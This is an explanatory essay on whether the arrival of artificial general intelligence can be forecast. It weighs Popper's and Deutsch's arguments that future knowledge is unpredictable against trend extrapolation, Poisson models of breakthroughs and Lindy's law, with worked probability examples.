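# Can the speed of scientific progress toward AGI be predicted?

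## What would have to be predicted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed form of AI that could do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments, investors and researchers want to know when it might arrive. A small field of forecasters makes estimates, called timelines, using surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets, projections of computing power and measurements of existing models. Other people think AGI's arrival cannot be predicted, because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

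In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, translates that into roughly 2028 or 2029 and notes that his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years. A critic can reply that AGI would be an invention and that nobody can foresee an invention. To give a date, Hassabis would have to know what is missing and how long it will take to find. Hassabis grants part of this. He told a podcast in January that AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). A breakthrough is a new idea or method that more of the same work would not have reached, so his date has to allow for discoveries that nobody has made.

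### Four things a forecast can be about

Forecasters and their critics may mean different things by predicting progress. One possible meaning is predicting what will be discovered. In 2015, a forecaster would have had to describe the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models are based on. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that anyone who could state a future idea would already have it, and his objection applies most directly to this kind of prediction.

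A forecaster can also predict the rate of progress on a measure, such as the price of a calculation or the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. This requires much less, because trend extrapolation only assumes that the measure will keep changing at its past rate. The forecaster need not say how engineers will achieve this.

The date of a named capability is harder to predict. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Predicting such a date requires both a rate of progress and the level at which the milestone is reached, measured on the same scale. Suppose a measure of ability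 doubles every six months. A milestone at 16 times today's level would take four doublings, or two years, while one at about 1,000 times today's level would take ten doublings, or five years. A forecaster with exactly the right rate could therefore still miss by three years by misjudging the level. If the milestone needs some ability that the measure does not track, the calculation cannot give a date.

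Finally, a forecast can be about effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. Language models largely drafted the review, and researchers checked it. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Hassabis is willing to estimate when AGI will arrive, but in a Davos conversation published by the World Economic Forum he described what follows it as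 "uncharted territory".

### Single events and totals

Life insurance shows that a total can be predictable even when the individual events are not. An insurer cannot tell which of its customers will die next year, but if it has 100,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying, it should expect 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from the expected number, is the square root of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 31. The total will then be within about 60 of 1,000 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty, which is close enough for the insurer to set a sensible premium.

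This only works if the insurer has many customers, because with 100 it should expect one death a year but would see none in more than a third of years. The deaths also have to be independent, which they would not be in an epidemic. Finally, the insurer has to know the 1 per cent death rate, in practice from long records of mortality, and the rate has to stay roughly the same.

If AI improves through thousands of small advances, research could meet these conditions, and its progress could resemble the large insurer's total. If AGI depends on one or two breakthroughs, the small insurer is the better comparison. Optimistic forecasts of AI also attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and so may speed up the progress they predict, a problem actuaries seldom face. The evidence that follows bears on how closely research resembles the large insurer's total.

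### Why the definition moves the date

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Large surveys of AI researchers use a higher bar, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so an HLMI forecast may refer to either definition.

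The step from "most" to "every" is large, since a system that excelled at nine-tenths of mental work and failed at the rest could count as AGI but fall well short of HLMI. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a question about whole occupations. Prediction platforms tend to choose targets that are too easy. They have to write criteria that someone can check, which narrows the target, and a narrower target is usually easier to reach.

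Other definitions are based on cognitive ability rather than work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as their standard, divided cognition into ten domains and scored AI systems on each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Some forecasting models instead predict "transformative AI", which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These are forecasts of AI's effects, though people often quote them beside forecasts of its capability.

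OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from another outlet in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The term once had contractual force in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer does.

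Seven weeks later Hassabis still placed AGI years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. In Kanchwala's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis and Brockman need not disagree about what any existing model can do, since Hassabis's standard requires the machine to make a great discovery of its own and Brockman's apparently does not.

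Below, AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as humans, except where a source defines it differently.

### How developers build an AI model

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers start with parameters that are close to random. They feed the network text, have it predict each next piece, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. This stage is called pretraining, and the measure of error is called the pretraining loss. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with results they can check, such as mathematics and programming.

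AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation developers use to train or run a model. Data is the text, images and records of attempted tasks from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods, including the network's design and the training procedure. When a better method reaches the same performance with less compute, researchers call this algorithmic progress. A company can buy more chips and, up to a point, more data, but someone has to think of a better algorithm, so the argument about foreseeing inventions applies mostly to algorithms.

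### How to state and test a forecast

A point forecast names a single date, such as "AGI in 2029". A probability distribution spreads the chances over many dates, such as 10 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2035 and 80 per cent by 2060, with the remainder for later or never. The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50 per cent, which is 2035 in this example. News reports often give only the median, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two forecasters with the same median of 2035 would have good reason to plan differently if one were nearly certain that AGI would arrive between 2033 and 2037 and the other thought 2028 and 2070 were both quite possible.

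Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70 per cent if, of many events given that chance, about 70 per cent happen. A single event cannot establish calibration, and AGI would arrive only once, so nobody has a record of dating it correctly. Sarma and colleagues also warn that calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

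A hindcast partly gets around the problem. The tester applies a forecasting method to only the data available by, say, 2010, uses it to predict 2020, and compares the prediction with what happened. This works much better for rates of progress, because many technologies have long records, than for AGI, because there is no earlier AGI to test the method on. Testers also know what happened, so they may unintentionally pick a method that fits it.

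### The two positions

People who think AGI cannot be dated can accept that chips will get cheaper and test scores will rise, but still question whether either trend has anything to do with finding an idea that AGI needs and researchers don't yet have. Extrapolation assumes that trends continue smoothly, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The link between what researchers measure and general intelligence is also unclear. As Sarma and colleagues put it, a system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the last 20 per cent contains.

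Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long a leading AI researcher at Meta, argues that current language models cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. If he is right, forecasters would have to predict when someone will find a replacement, and no existing curve measures that. AI might not speed up the search, because systems without the needed abilities may also be unable to invent designs that have them. On this view, assigning a probability to each year would not help, because those probabilities would have no more evidence behind them than a single predicted date.

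The opposing case rests on trends and does not require anyone to foresee a discovery. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes three of them. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. Three more years at that pace would increase effective compute 1,000-fold.

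The algorithmic part matters most to the argument because it consists of inventions. Nobody could have listed them in advance, yet their combined effect grew fairly steadily over a decade. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that effect to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. An insurer's total claims are predictable for the same reason, because they combine many small contributions. If AI systems take over part of the research, ideas may also come faster. Forecasters can add that people who refuse to forecast still act on a guess. A government that makes no preparation for AGI by 2030 is acting as if the chance were low.

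The same report calls growth in compute fairly easy to forecast, but how that compute translates into capability hard to forecast. The two camps divide over this second step. Both can agree that nobody knows what the next discovery will be and that some measures have moved steadily, but they disagree on whether those trends are enough to estimate how far away AGI is and predict a date.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes treating AI as normal science as long as simple scaling models, which relate performance to the resources used in training, keep predicting results. It would take abrupt failures across many domains as a sign of a break. Forecasters could use this test each year to check whether a trend had held so far, but not to determine how far along the trend AGI lies.

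## The argument that future knowledge cannot be known in advance

The philosopher of science Karl Popper was briefly a Marxist as a teenager in Vienna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says he was later appalled that Austrian Marxists had in effect welcomed fascism as a necessary step toward the collapse of capitalism. Popper used the word "historicism" for the wider belief that history follows laws or patterns, and that whoever finds them can predict its course. In essays of 1944 and 1945, he argued that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the book edition, *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted it by logic alone. Critics of AGI forecasts use the same argument today.

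### Popper's five steps

Popper argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that forecasts history as physics forecasts the motion of planets.
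5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a science, collapses.

To turn this into an argument about AGI, replace history with the development of AI.

*Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun a finite supply of resources and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. But by leaving new knowledge out, he in effect predicted that there would be little of it. Someone who expected farming to keep improving would have come closer, even without being able to name a single improvement.

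The argument depends on the second step. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. McDonough points out that Popper admitted this reasoning was not a logical proof and said he had given one elsewhere.

Popper immediately added that the argument does not refute every kind of social prediction, since economists may still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that a specified set of tax cuts, in an economy whose state is known, will produce growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. Popper was arguing against unconditional and much grander claims, such as Marx's that capitalism must give way to socialism.

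Later in the book, Popper separated "technological predictions" from "prophecies". An engineer who says that a shelter built in a certain way will survive a typhoon is making a technological prediction. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because people can prepare for the typhoon but cannot prevent it. AI researchers make technological predictions when they say how well a model will perform if they train it with ten times the compute. "AGI will arrive in 2029" is unconditional. To derive it from the researchers' prediction, a forecaster must also predict that companies will keep paying for the compute and that the resulting model will amount to AGI. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places forecasts of the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and transform society, on the border between Popper's two categories.

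Popper's separate objection to extrapolating trends may be more useful for judging AI forecasts. Unlike a law of physics, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He noted that even population growth that has gone on for thousands of years could change within a decade. So a forecaster who relies on a trend ought to explain what keeps it going and give evidence that this will continue. Forecasters may or may not have that evidence, so the objection leaves open whether anyone can predict AGI.

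### MacIntyre's wheel

The best-known illustration of Popper's second step comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concluded that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

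*The Hard Problem of Future of Science* applies the same reasoning to physics. A forecaster in 1901 could not have predicted that somebody would formulate the general theory of relativity without knowing Einstein's field equations, because he would have needed them to specify the theory in enough detail.

This argument works only if the forecaster has to identify a discovery by its content, but he can often identify it by the problem it solves. Astronomers in 1901 knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Without any notion of curved space-time, one of them could have correctly predicted that physicists would explain the discrepancy by 1930. The Stone Age speaker could likewise have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. David Gordon notes in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* that some people did predict television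 at the beginning of the twentieth century, although they did not know how to make a television set.

Most definitions of AGI state what the machine would be able to do and leave open how it would work, so they are more like "an easier way to move heavy loads" than a description of a wheel. A forecaster can therefore say what he expects even though nobody yet knows how to build it, and other people can check whether it has happened. MacIntyre's argument has more force against someone who claims to know which missing idea will lead to AGI, because the more exactly that person describes the idea, the closer he comes to having it.

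### A machine that predicts itself

Popper published the separate proof he mentioned in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics and, at greater length, in *The Open Universe* (1982). *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary: no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper was attacking an old idea about determinism, that an intelligence which knew the laws of nature and the position of every particle could calculate the whole future. He gave this intelligence a body. As Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, explains, Popper's predictor knows all the laws of physics and can perform any relevant calculation, but it is also a physical object and part of the system whose future it calculates. A simplified version of the proof runs like this:

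1. At noon, a machine sets out to predict what answer it will print at one o'clock.
2. The answer depends on everything the machine does between noon and one, so the machine has to work through those operations in advance.
3. Making the prediction is one of those operations. The machine therefore has to calculate itself calculating, and so on.
4. Working through every operation takes at least as long as performing it. The machine reaches the result at one o'clock or later, when it is no longer a prediction.
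5. Several machines that exchange results form one larger machine, so the same limit applies to them. A society of scientists is such a group, and it cannot predict its own future knowledge.

The fourth step needs a qualification, because a machine that always prints zero can easily predict itself by taking a shortcut. The proof can show at most that a machine cannot predict all of its own results. In 1950 Popper also argued from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecidable. He argued that a machine cannot work out beforehand whether it will be able to answer such a question about itself. Critics have replied that an engineer could build the machine to return an error message whenever it meets such a question, which anyone could predict.

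Later philosophers found a simpler way to make a perfect predictor fail. In Takács's example, a device will light either a red bulb or a blue bulb at noon. A superintelligent computer that has complete information about the device must predict which one by pressing a red or blue button at 11:59. But the device has a sensor that detects which button was pressed and a small circuit that lights the other bulb. If *P* is the prediction and *A* is the outcome, the circuit guarantees that *A* = not-*P*, while a correct prediction requires *P* = *A*. Both can hold only if *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible, so more knowledge or faster calculation would not help.

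An outside observer seems to escape this. By watching the computer and the device without communicating with either, the observer can work out that the computer will press blue and the red bulb will then light. The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers concluded in 2010 that the paradox arises only for a predictor inside the system whose prediction becomes known there. Victor Gijsbers disagreed in 2023, arguing that if the observer follows a procedure the device could also carry out, the device can calculate the observer's prediction itself and do the opposite, even if nobody reveals it. Gijsbers related this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Takács sides with Gijsbers, and reports that Rummens has since rejected the comparison as a mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

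The dispute has limited bearing on AGI forecasts. Even on Gijsbers's view, the result is only that no predictor can be right about every system, and showing this requires a system designed to contradict predictions. AI researchers generally don't try to prove forecasters wrong, but they do react to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues noted that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. Marx's prediction of revolution may instead have helped prevent it. McDonough suggests that capitalists who read his account of capitalism's weaknesses could use it to reform the system.

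Such reactions make forecasting harder but not impossible. Suppose that a public forecast of AGI in 2030 would alarm governments so much that they delayed it until 2060, and that each year later in the forecast would make AGI arrive half a year sooner. A forecast of 2040 would then be wrong, because AGI would arrive in 2055, but a forecast of 2050 would be right. A forecaster who understands how people will react can therefore look for a date that stays correct after it is published. This is not possible with the two bulbs, because the only possible predictions are red and blue. In practice nobody knows the size of the reaction, so it is another source of error.

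A bigger limitation is that Popper's proof concerns results, and forecasting a rate does not require knowing them. The machine that cannot predict what it will print at one o'clock may still be able to calculate, from its speed and power consumption alone, how many operations it will complete by then and how much electricity it will use. Similarly, someone who solves the same newspaper's crossword every morning in about twenty minutes can predict when she will finish tomorrow's, although she cannot know any of the answers tonight. The costs of many technologies have also fallen at fairly steady rates, even though engineers still had to work out how to make each saving.

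The crossword prediction depends on the puzzle having a guaranteed solution, its difficulty varying little from day to day, and the solver having a long record with similar puzzles. AGI might be achievable in principle, but researchers have never achieved it and do not know how hard it is.

### Deutsch on prophecy and AGI

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has done the most to bring Popper's argument into debates about AI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he used "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can yet know. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they understand how the Earth and Moon move. Nobody has a comparable explanation of which ideas people will think of, so for Deutsch a forecast of future discoveries is prophecy, however much data supports it. Popper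 drew the line differently, calling a typhoon warning a prophecy, while Deutsch would count it as a prediction.

*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, summarises a talk in which Deutsch argued that people cannot apply probabilities to the future growth of knowledge. He reasoned that assigning probabilities requires knowing the possible outcomes, and people do not know the outcomes, the steps leading to them, or the options they will have along the way.

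The argument is plainly right about some questions. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the possible industries of 2000 and given each a probability. But anyone can list the possible dates for AGI, which are each future year or never, even without knowing how AGI would work. The forecaster still has to decide how probable each answer is, and Deutsch can fairly ask where those probabilities come from. To answer him, the forecaster needs a measured rate or a set of comparable cases. Either could logically exist, so whether one does is a question of fact.

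Deutsch himself made such a forecast in the talk. He said that "good guys" will make faster progress than "bad guys", and one of his supporters explained in the comments that peaceful, cooperative societies are better suited to making discoveries. This claim is about how fast knowledge will grow, and it doesn't require knowing what anyone will discover. The post's author also asked how Deutsch could know that past forecasters had consistently erred in one direction if the future was unknowable. The supporter replied that Deutsch's optimism was conditional: people can flourish if they learn how. That makes his optimism consistent with an unknowable future, but his claim about relative speed is still a forecast.

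His view of AGI also rests on a claim about minds. According to Velthoven and Marcus's *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024), Deutsch thinks that AGI is achievable but will first require a breakthrough in philosophy. In his view, people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, and nobody knows how they do either. He expects no amount of progress in existing AI to produce AGI until somebody works this out. In a 2012 essay, he compared the hope of building AGI without understanding it to the hope that skyscrapers will fly if builders make them tall enough.

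The comparison assumes that people must understand a thing before they can make it, which is not always true. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat engines. Farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Similarly, developers of neural networks let training set the parameters and often cannot explain how the resulting model produces its answers. Perhaps no training process will produce creativity, but showing this would require evidence about training, which Popper's argument does not provide.

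Velthoven and Marcus argue that current AI, like a calculator, can help scientists but cannot formulate new explanations, because it learns by adjusting probabilities to fit data. In Popper's account of how knowledge grows, theories come first and observations serve to test them. The calculator comparison is outdated in at least one respect, since AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics. A follower of Deutsch might answer that a proof is not an explanation of how the world works. Deutsch's definition of AGI is also more demanding, since it requires the ability to create any explanation that a person could. His argument bears on AGI as defined here only to the extent that economically valuable work requires new explanations.

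### Does not knowing what mean not knowing when?

Even if Popper was right about the content of future knowledge, we can conclude that the timing of discoveries is unpredictable only by also assuming that nobody can estimate when a discovery will come without knowing what it is. Neither Popper's five steps nor his proof about self-prediction establishes this assumption.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher was as sceptical as Popper about foreseeing the content of science, but he rejected the premise. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) saw no inherent difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, only in predicting its nature. He added that less detailed forecasts are more secure. An observer may be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet high, give or take 5 feet, and more sure if the margin is 10 feet. Similarly, "AGI this century" is a safer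 prediction than "AGI between 2028 and 2032", and both are safer than any description of how AGI will work.

Rescher also pointed out that nobody can estimate how much knowledge remains undiscovered, because nobody knows how much there is to find. Geologists can make such estimates for gold or oil because they know the size of the Earth. The lack of any similar limit for knowledge is much more damaging to AGI forecasts than the logical difficulty. When Hassabis says that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, he is estimating what remains undiscovered without knowing the total.

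LessWrong's members have used chess to argue about whether people can predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. An observer cannot predict the moves of a much stronger player, since otherwise he could play equally well himself, but he can still be confident about who will win. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* credits this reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who used it to argue that people can know general facts about a mind more capable than their own.

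One of Deutsch's supporters answered that chess programs are poor examples because they do not create new knowledge. He agreed that human players do create it, and that a weak player can still expect to lose to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He said people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in narrow areas, just as a writer can predict that she will finish a book before she has worked out the whole plot. But he thought this had little to do with large-scale predictions that depend on new types of knowledge. His opponent objected that nobody had defined a "type" of knowledge, and that he could predict good sales for a favourite novelist's next book although he could not have written it. The supporter replied that writers are a familiar phenomenon, and that predictions become less useful the less one knows about the process behind them.

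That last reply is sensible, but it concedes a good deal. If familiarity with the process makes some new knowledge predictable, then logic does not forbid such predictions, and the two sides disagree only about how familiar AI research is. Chess is very familiar. Its rules are fixed, and the players' ratings summarise thousands of earlier games. Under the standard Elo formula, a player whose rating is higher by *D* points should score on average

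1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. With a lead of 400 points this comes to about 0.91. The observer's confidence comes from that record and owes nothing to insight into the moves. Researchers have no ratings for their contest with the problem of AGI. The chess reply also concerns who will win, which is an easier question than how many moves the game will last.

Other philosophers have attacked the second step. Gordon's main objection, in Mises Wire, is that Popper made it true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now. Gordon compares this to a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Gordon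 accepts that the past was full of discoveries nobody anticipated, and he expects the future to be the same. But that is a conclusion from experience, and anyone who draws it assumes that a long record will continue, as trend forecasters do.

Peter Urbach went further in his 1978 article "Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?" A 2004 reconstruction in *Synthese* upheld the argument about future knowledge against some of its critics, but concluded that it depends on a weak form of historicism. Popper's first step does seem to be historicist in this weak sense, since it is a general claim about what drives history, and the argument needs it to hold in the future as well as in the past.

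### Early dates and late dates

The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI risk debate, has carried both the argument and replies to it. One post there attacks *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid path to superhuman AI. The writer had believed for about ten years that AI was the greatest threat to humanity, until Deutsch's work changed his mind. He argues that forecasting the growth of knowledge is logically impossible, and that no amount of data or statistics will help. He also rejects the defence that the scenario might be wrong "only about the timeline", because this still assumes that the necessary ideas will come.

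A few paragraphs later, he himself forecasts that AI will keep improving and will automate narrow tasks but will not cause long-term unemployment, and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. All of this depends on what people discover, including whether somebody finds the idea that AGI supposedly needs. If nobody can know when that idea will come, nobody can rule out its coming next year, so the argument counts against a confident forecast of 2100 as much as against one of 2029. Deutsch seems to accept this. He ended his 2012 essay by granting that a single idea might be all that stands between researchers and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

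Scientists have often been too confident that something could not be done. Rescher cites Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who dismissed speculation about atomic bombs and thought it "highly improbable" that atoms held any appreciable amount of energy that people could tap. Millikan, like Malthus, reasoned from what was known at the time, and later discoveries proved him wrong.

Another exchange on the forum shows how hard it is to use the argument only against early dates for AGI. A poster had argued that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely. Even if researchers soon found the new approach that he thought AGI needed, he wrote, they were extremely unlikely to turn it into a working AGI within seven years. In the discussion he cited Deutsch's point that knowing future science is equivalent to discovering it. A commenter asked whether he meant that the probability of seven years being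 enough was below 90 per cent, which the commenter did not dispute, or that it was below 10 per cent. If nobody can know how long the work would take, the commenter said, that is no reason to believe the stronger claim.

The commenter pointed to language models, which between 2018 and 2025 went from early experiments to abilities that would have seemed far out of reach at the start. He suggested beginning near even odds. The poster replied that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made neural networks dominant, came about four decades after the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters. He also cited LeCun, who published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that carrying it out would take at least another decade, or at least twelve years in all. The poster warned against treating such plans as forecasts,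 and admitted that his own confidence was an intuition formed by watching the field.

Neither set of examples settles the matter, because each man chose the start and end dates for his own examples, as the poster acknowledged. But their disagreement was about evidence and no longer involved Deutsch's argument. Someone can still reasonably think AGI is unlikely in any particular year because important new ideas are rare. To say how unlikely, they need to estimate how often such ideas arrive and how many AGI requires.

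## Models of how breakthroughs arrive, and how many AGI may need

Suppose researchers make *r* breakthroughs a year on average, and AGI needs *k* more. If breakthroughs come at random and independently of one another, *r* and *k* are enough to calculate how long the wait will probably be and how uncertain it is, even if nobody knows what the breakthroughs are. Physicists use the same model, called a Poisson process, for radioactive decay, because they can't predict which atom will decay next but know the average rate very accurately.

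### From a rate to a range of dates

To find the chance that *t* years pass without a breakthrough, divide them into *n* short intervals. Each interval has a chance of *rt*/*n* of containing one, so the chance that all of them are empty is

(1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n*

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, *r* is 0.1, and the chance of a decade without one is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent.

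A wait of this kind has a mean of 1/*r* years and a standard deviation that is also 1/*r*. If AGI needs *k* breakthroughs, the total wait is the sum of *k* such waits, so its mean is *k*/*r*. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, also adds up when the waits are independent. It comes to *k*/*r*², which makes the standard deviation √*k*/*r*. Dividing this by the mean gives the relative spread:

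(√*k*/*r*) ÷ (*k*/*r*) = 1/√*k*

The rate cancels out, so the relative spread depends only on the number of breakthroughs. In every row of this table the average wait is ten years:

| Breakthroughs needed | Breakthroughs per year | Standard deviation | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.5 to 30 years |
| 2 | 0.2 | 7.1 years | 1.8 to 24 years |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 years | 3.9 to 18 years |
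| 25 | 2.5 | 2 years | 7 to 13.5 years |

A forecaster can give a date that is useful for planning if AGI needs 25 small steps, but not if it needs one rare step. In that case, even a forecaster who knows the rate exactly cannot say whether AGI will come next year or in the 2050s. Waiting does not help, because a constant rate means the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. If the average wait is ten years at the start, it is still ten years after nine years without a breakthrough.

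The narrow range in the last row depends on the assumed rate being right. If the true rate is 1.25 a year instead of 2.5, the average wait is 20 years, and having many steps doesn't correct the error. The range also assumes that the steps are independent, but a collapse in funding could slow all 25 at once. The record of algorithmic progress includes both large and small advances, so the forecaster has to count *r* and *k* in the same units. Counting only advances as large as the transformer gives a low rate and a small number still needed, while counting every useful training trick raises both.

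The average wait also depends on how many of the missing discoveries AGI needs and whether they must come in order. If any one of three discoveries would be enough, and each has a rate of 0.1 a year, the rates add up to 0.3 and the average wait falls to about three years. If AGI needs all three and researchers can look for them at the same time, the average is about 18 years. If each discovery depends on the one before, the average is 30 years.

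Hassabis has forecast one or two more breakthroughs and AGI in two to three years. If AGI needs two breakthroughs and the average wait for both is two and a half years, breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.8 a year. The 90 per cent range for AGI's arrival then runs from about five months to six years, and the chance that it arrives between two and three years from now is only about 22 per cent. A window as narrow as his would be reasonable only if the remaining breakthroughs had mostly been made already, leaving engineering work that a company can schedule. He may think they have been, since he knows of unpublished research at DeepMind.

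### Lindy's law

Most forecasters have no good estimate of the rate of breakthroughs, because AI has had few large ones and people disagree about which events to count. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb for someone who knows only how long ago the last event happened.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the idea in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) with the example of a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds a sign giving the time since the last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another within the hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous gap. If it was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

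To turn this into a formula, assume that the visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point in the gap between two eruptions. Let *T* be the time since the last one. The next will come within a further time *x* only if at least *T*/(*T* + *x*) of the gap has already passed, and the chance of that is

1 − *T*/(*T* + *x*) = *x*/(*x* + *T*)

For the second geyser this is 60/70, or 86 per cent. The Poisson model gives the same formula if the forecaster starts without knowing even the rate's order of magnitude.

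In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published the same month, Alexander used the law to argue against people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach. The transformer appeared nine years ago. If AGI needs one more advance of that size, the law gives a chance of *x*/(*x* + 9) that it arrives within *x* years, which is 25 per cent for three years and 50 per cent for nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years. Alexander pointed out that people who expect language models alone to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

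The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 5 per cent chance that it will take more than 171. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls so slowly. Alexander's argument therefore counters the certainty that a new paradigm is decades away, but it doesn't justify being certain that one is close.

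The choice of reference event makes a large difference. Alexander's list of landmarks starts with neural networks in the 1950s and ends with the models of 2024 that reason step by step before answering. Four of them give these results:

| Next advance as large as | Years since | Chance within 3 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 9 years |
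| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 16 years |
| The multi-layer network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 59 years |

The law cannot be used to determine how large an advance AGI still needs, so forecasts based on it depend on the forecaster's view of that. Someone can expect AGI almost at once if they think it needs only another advance like step-by-step reasoning, or in a lifetime if they think researchers must go back to the 1960s and start again.

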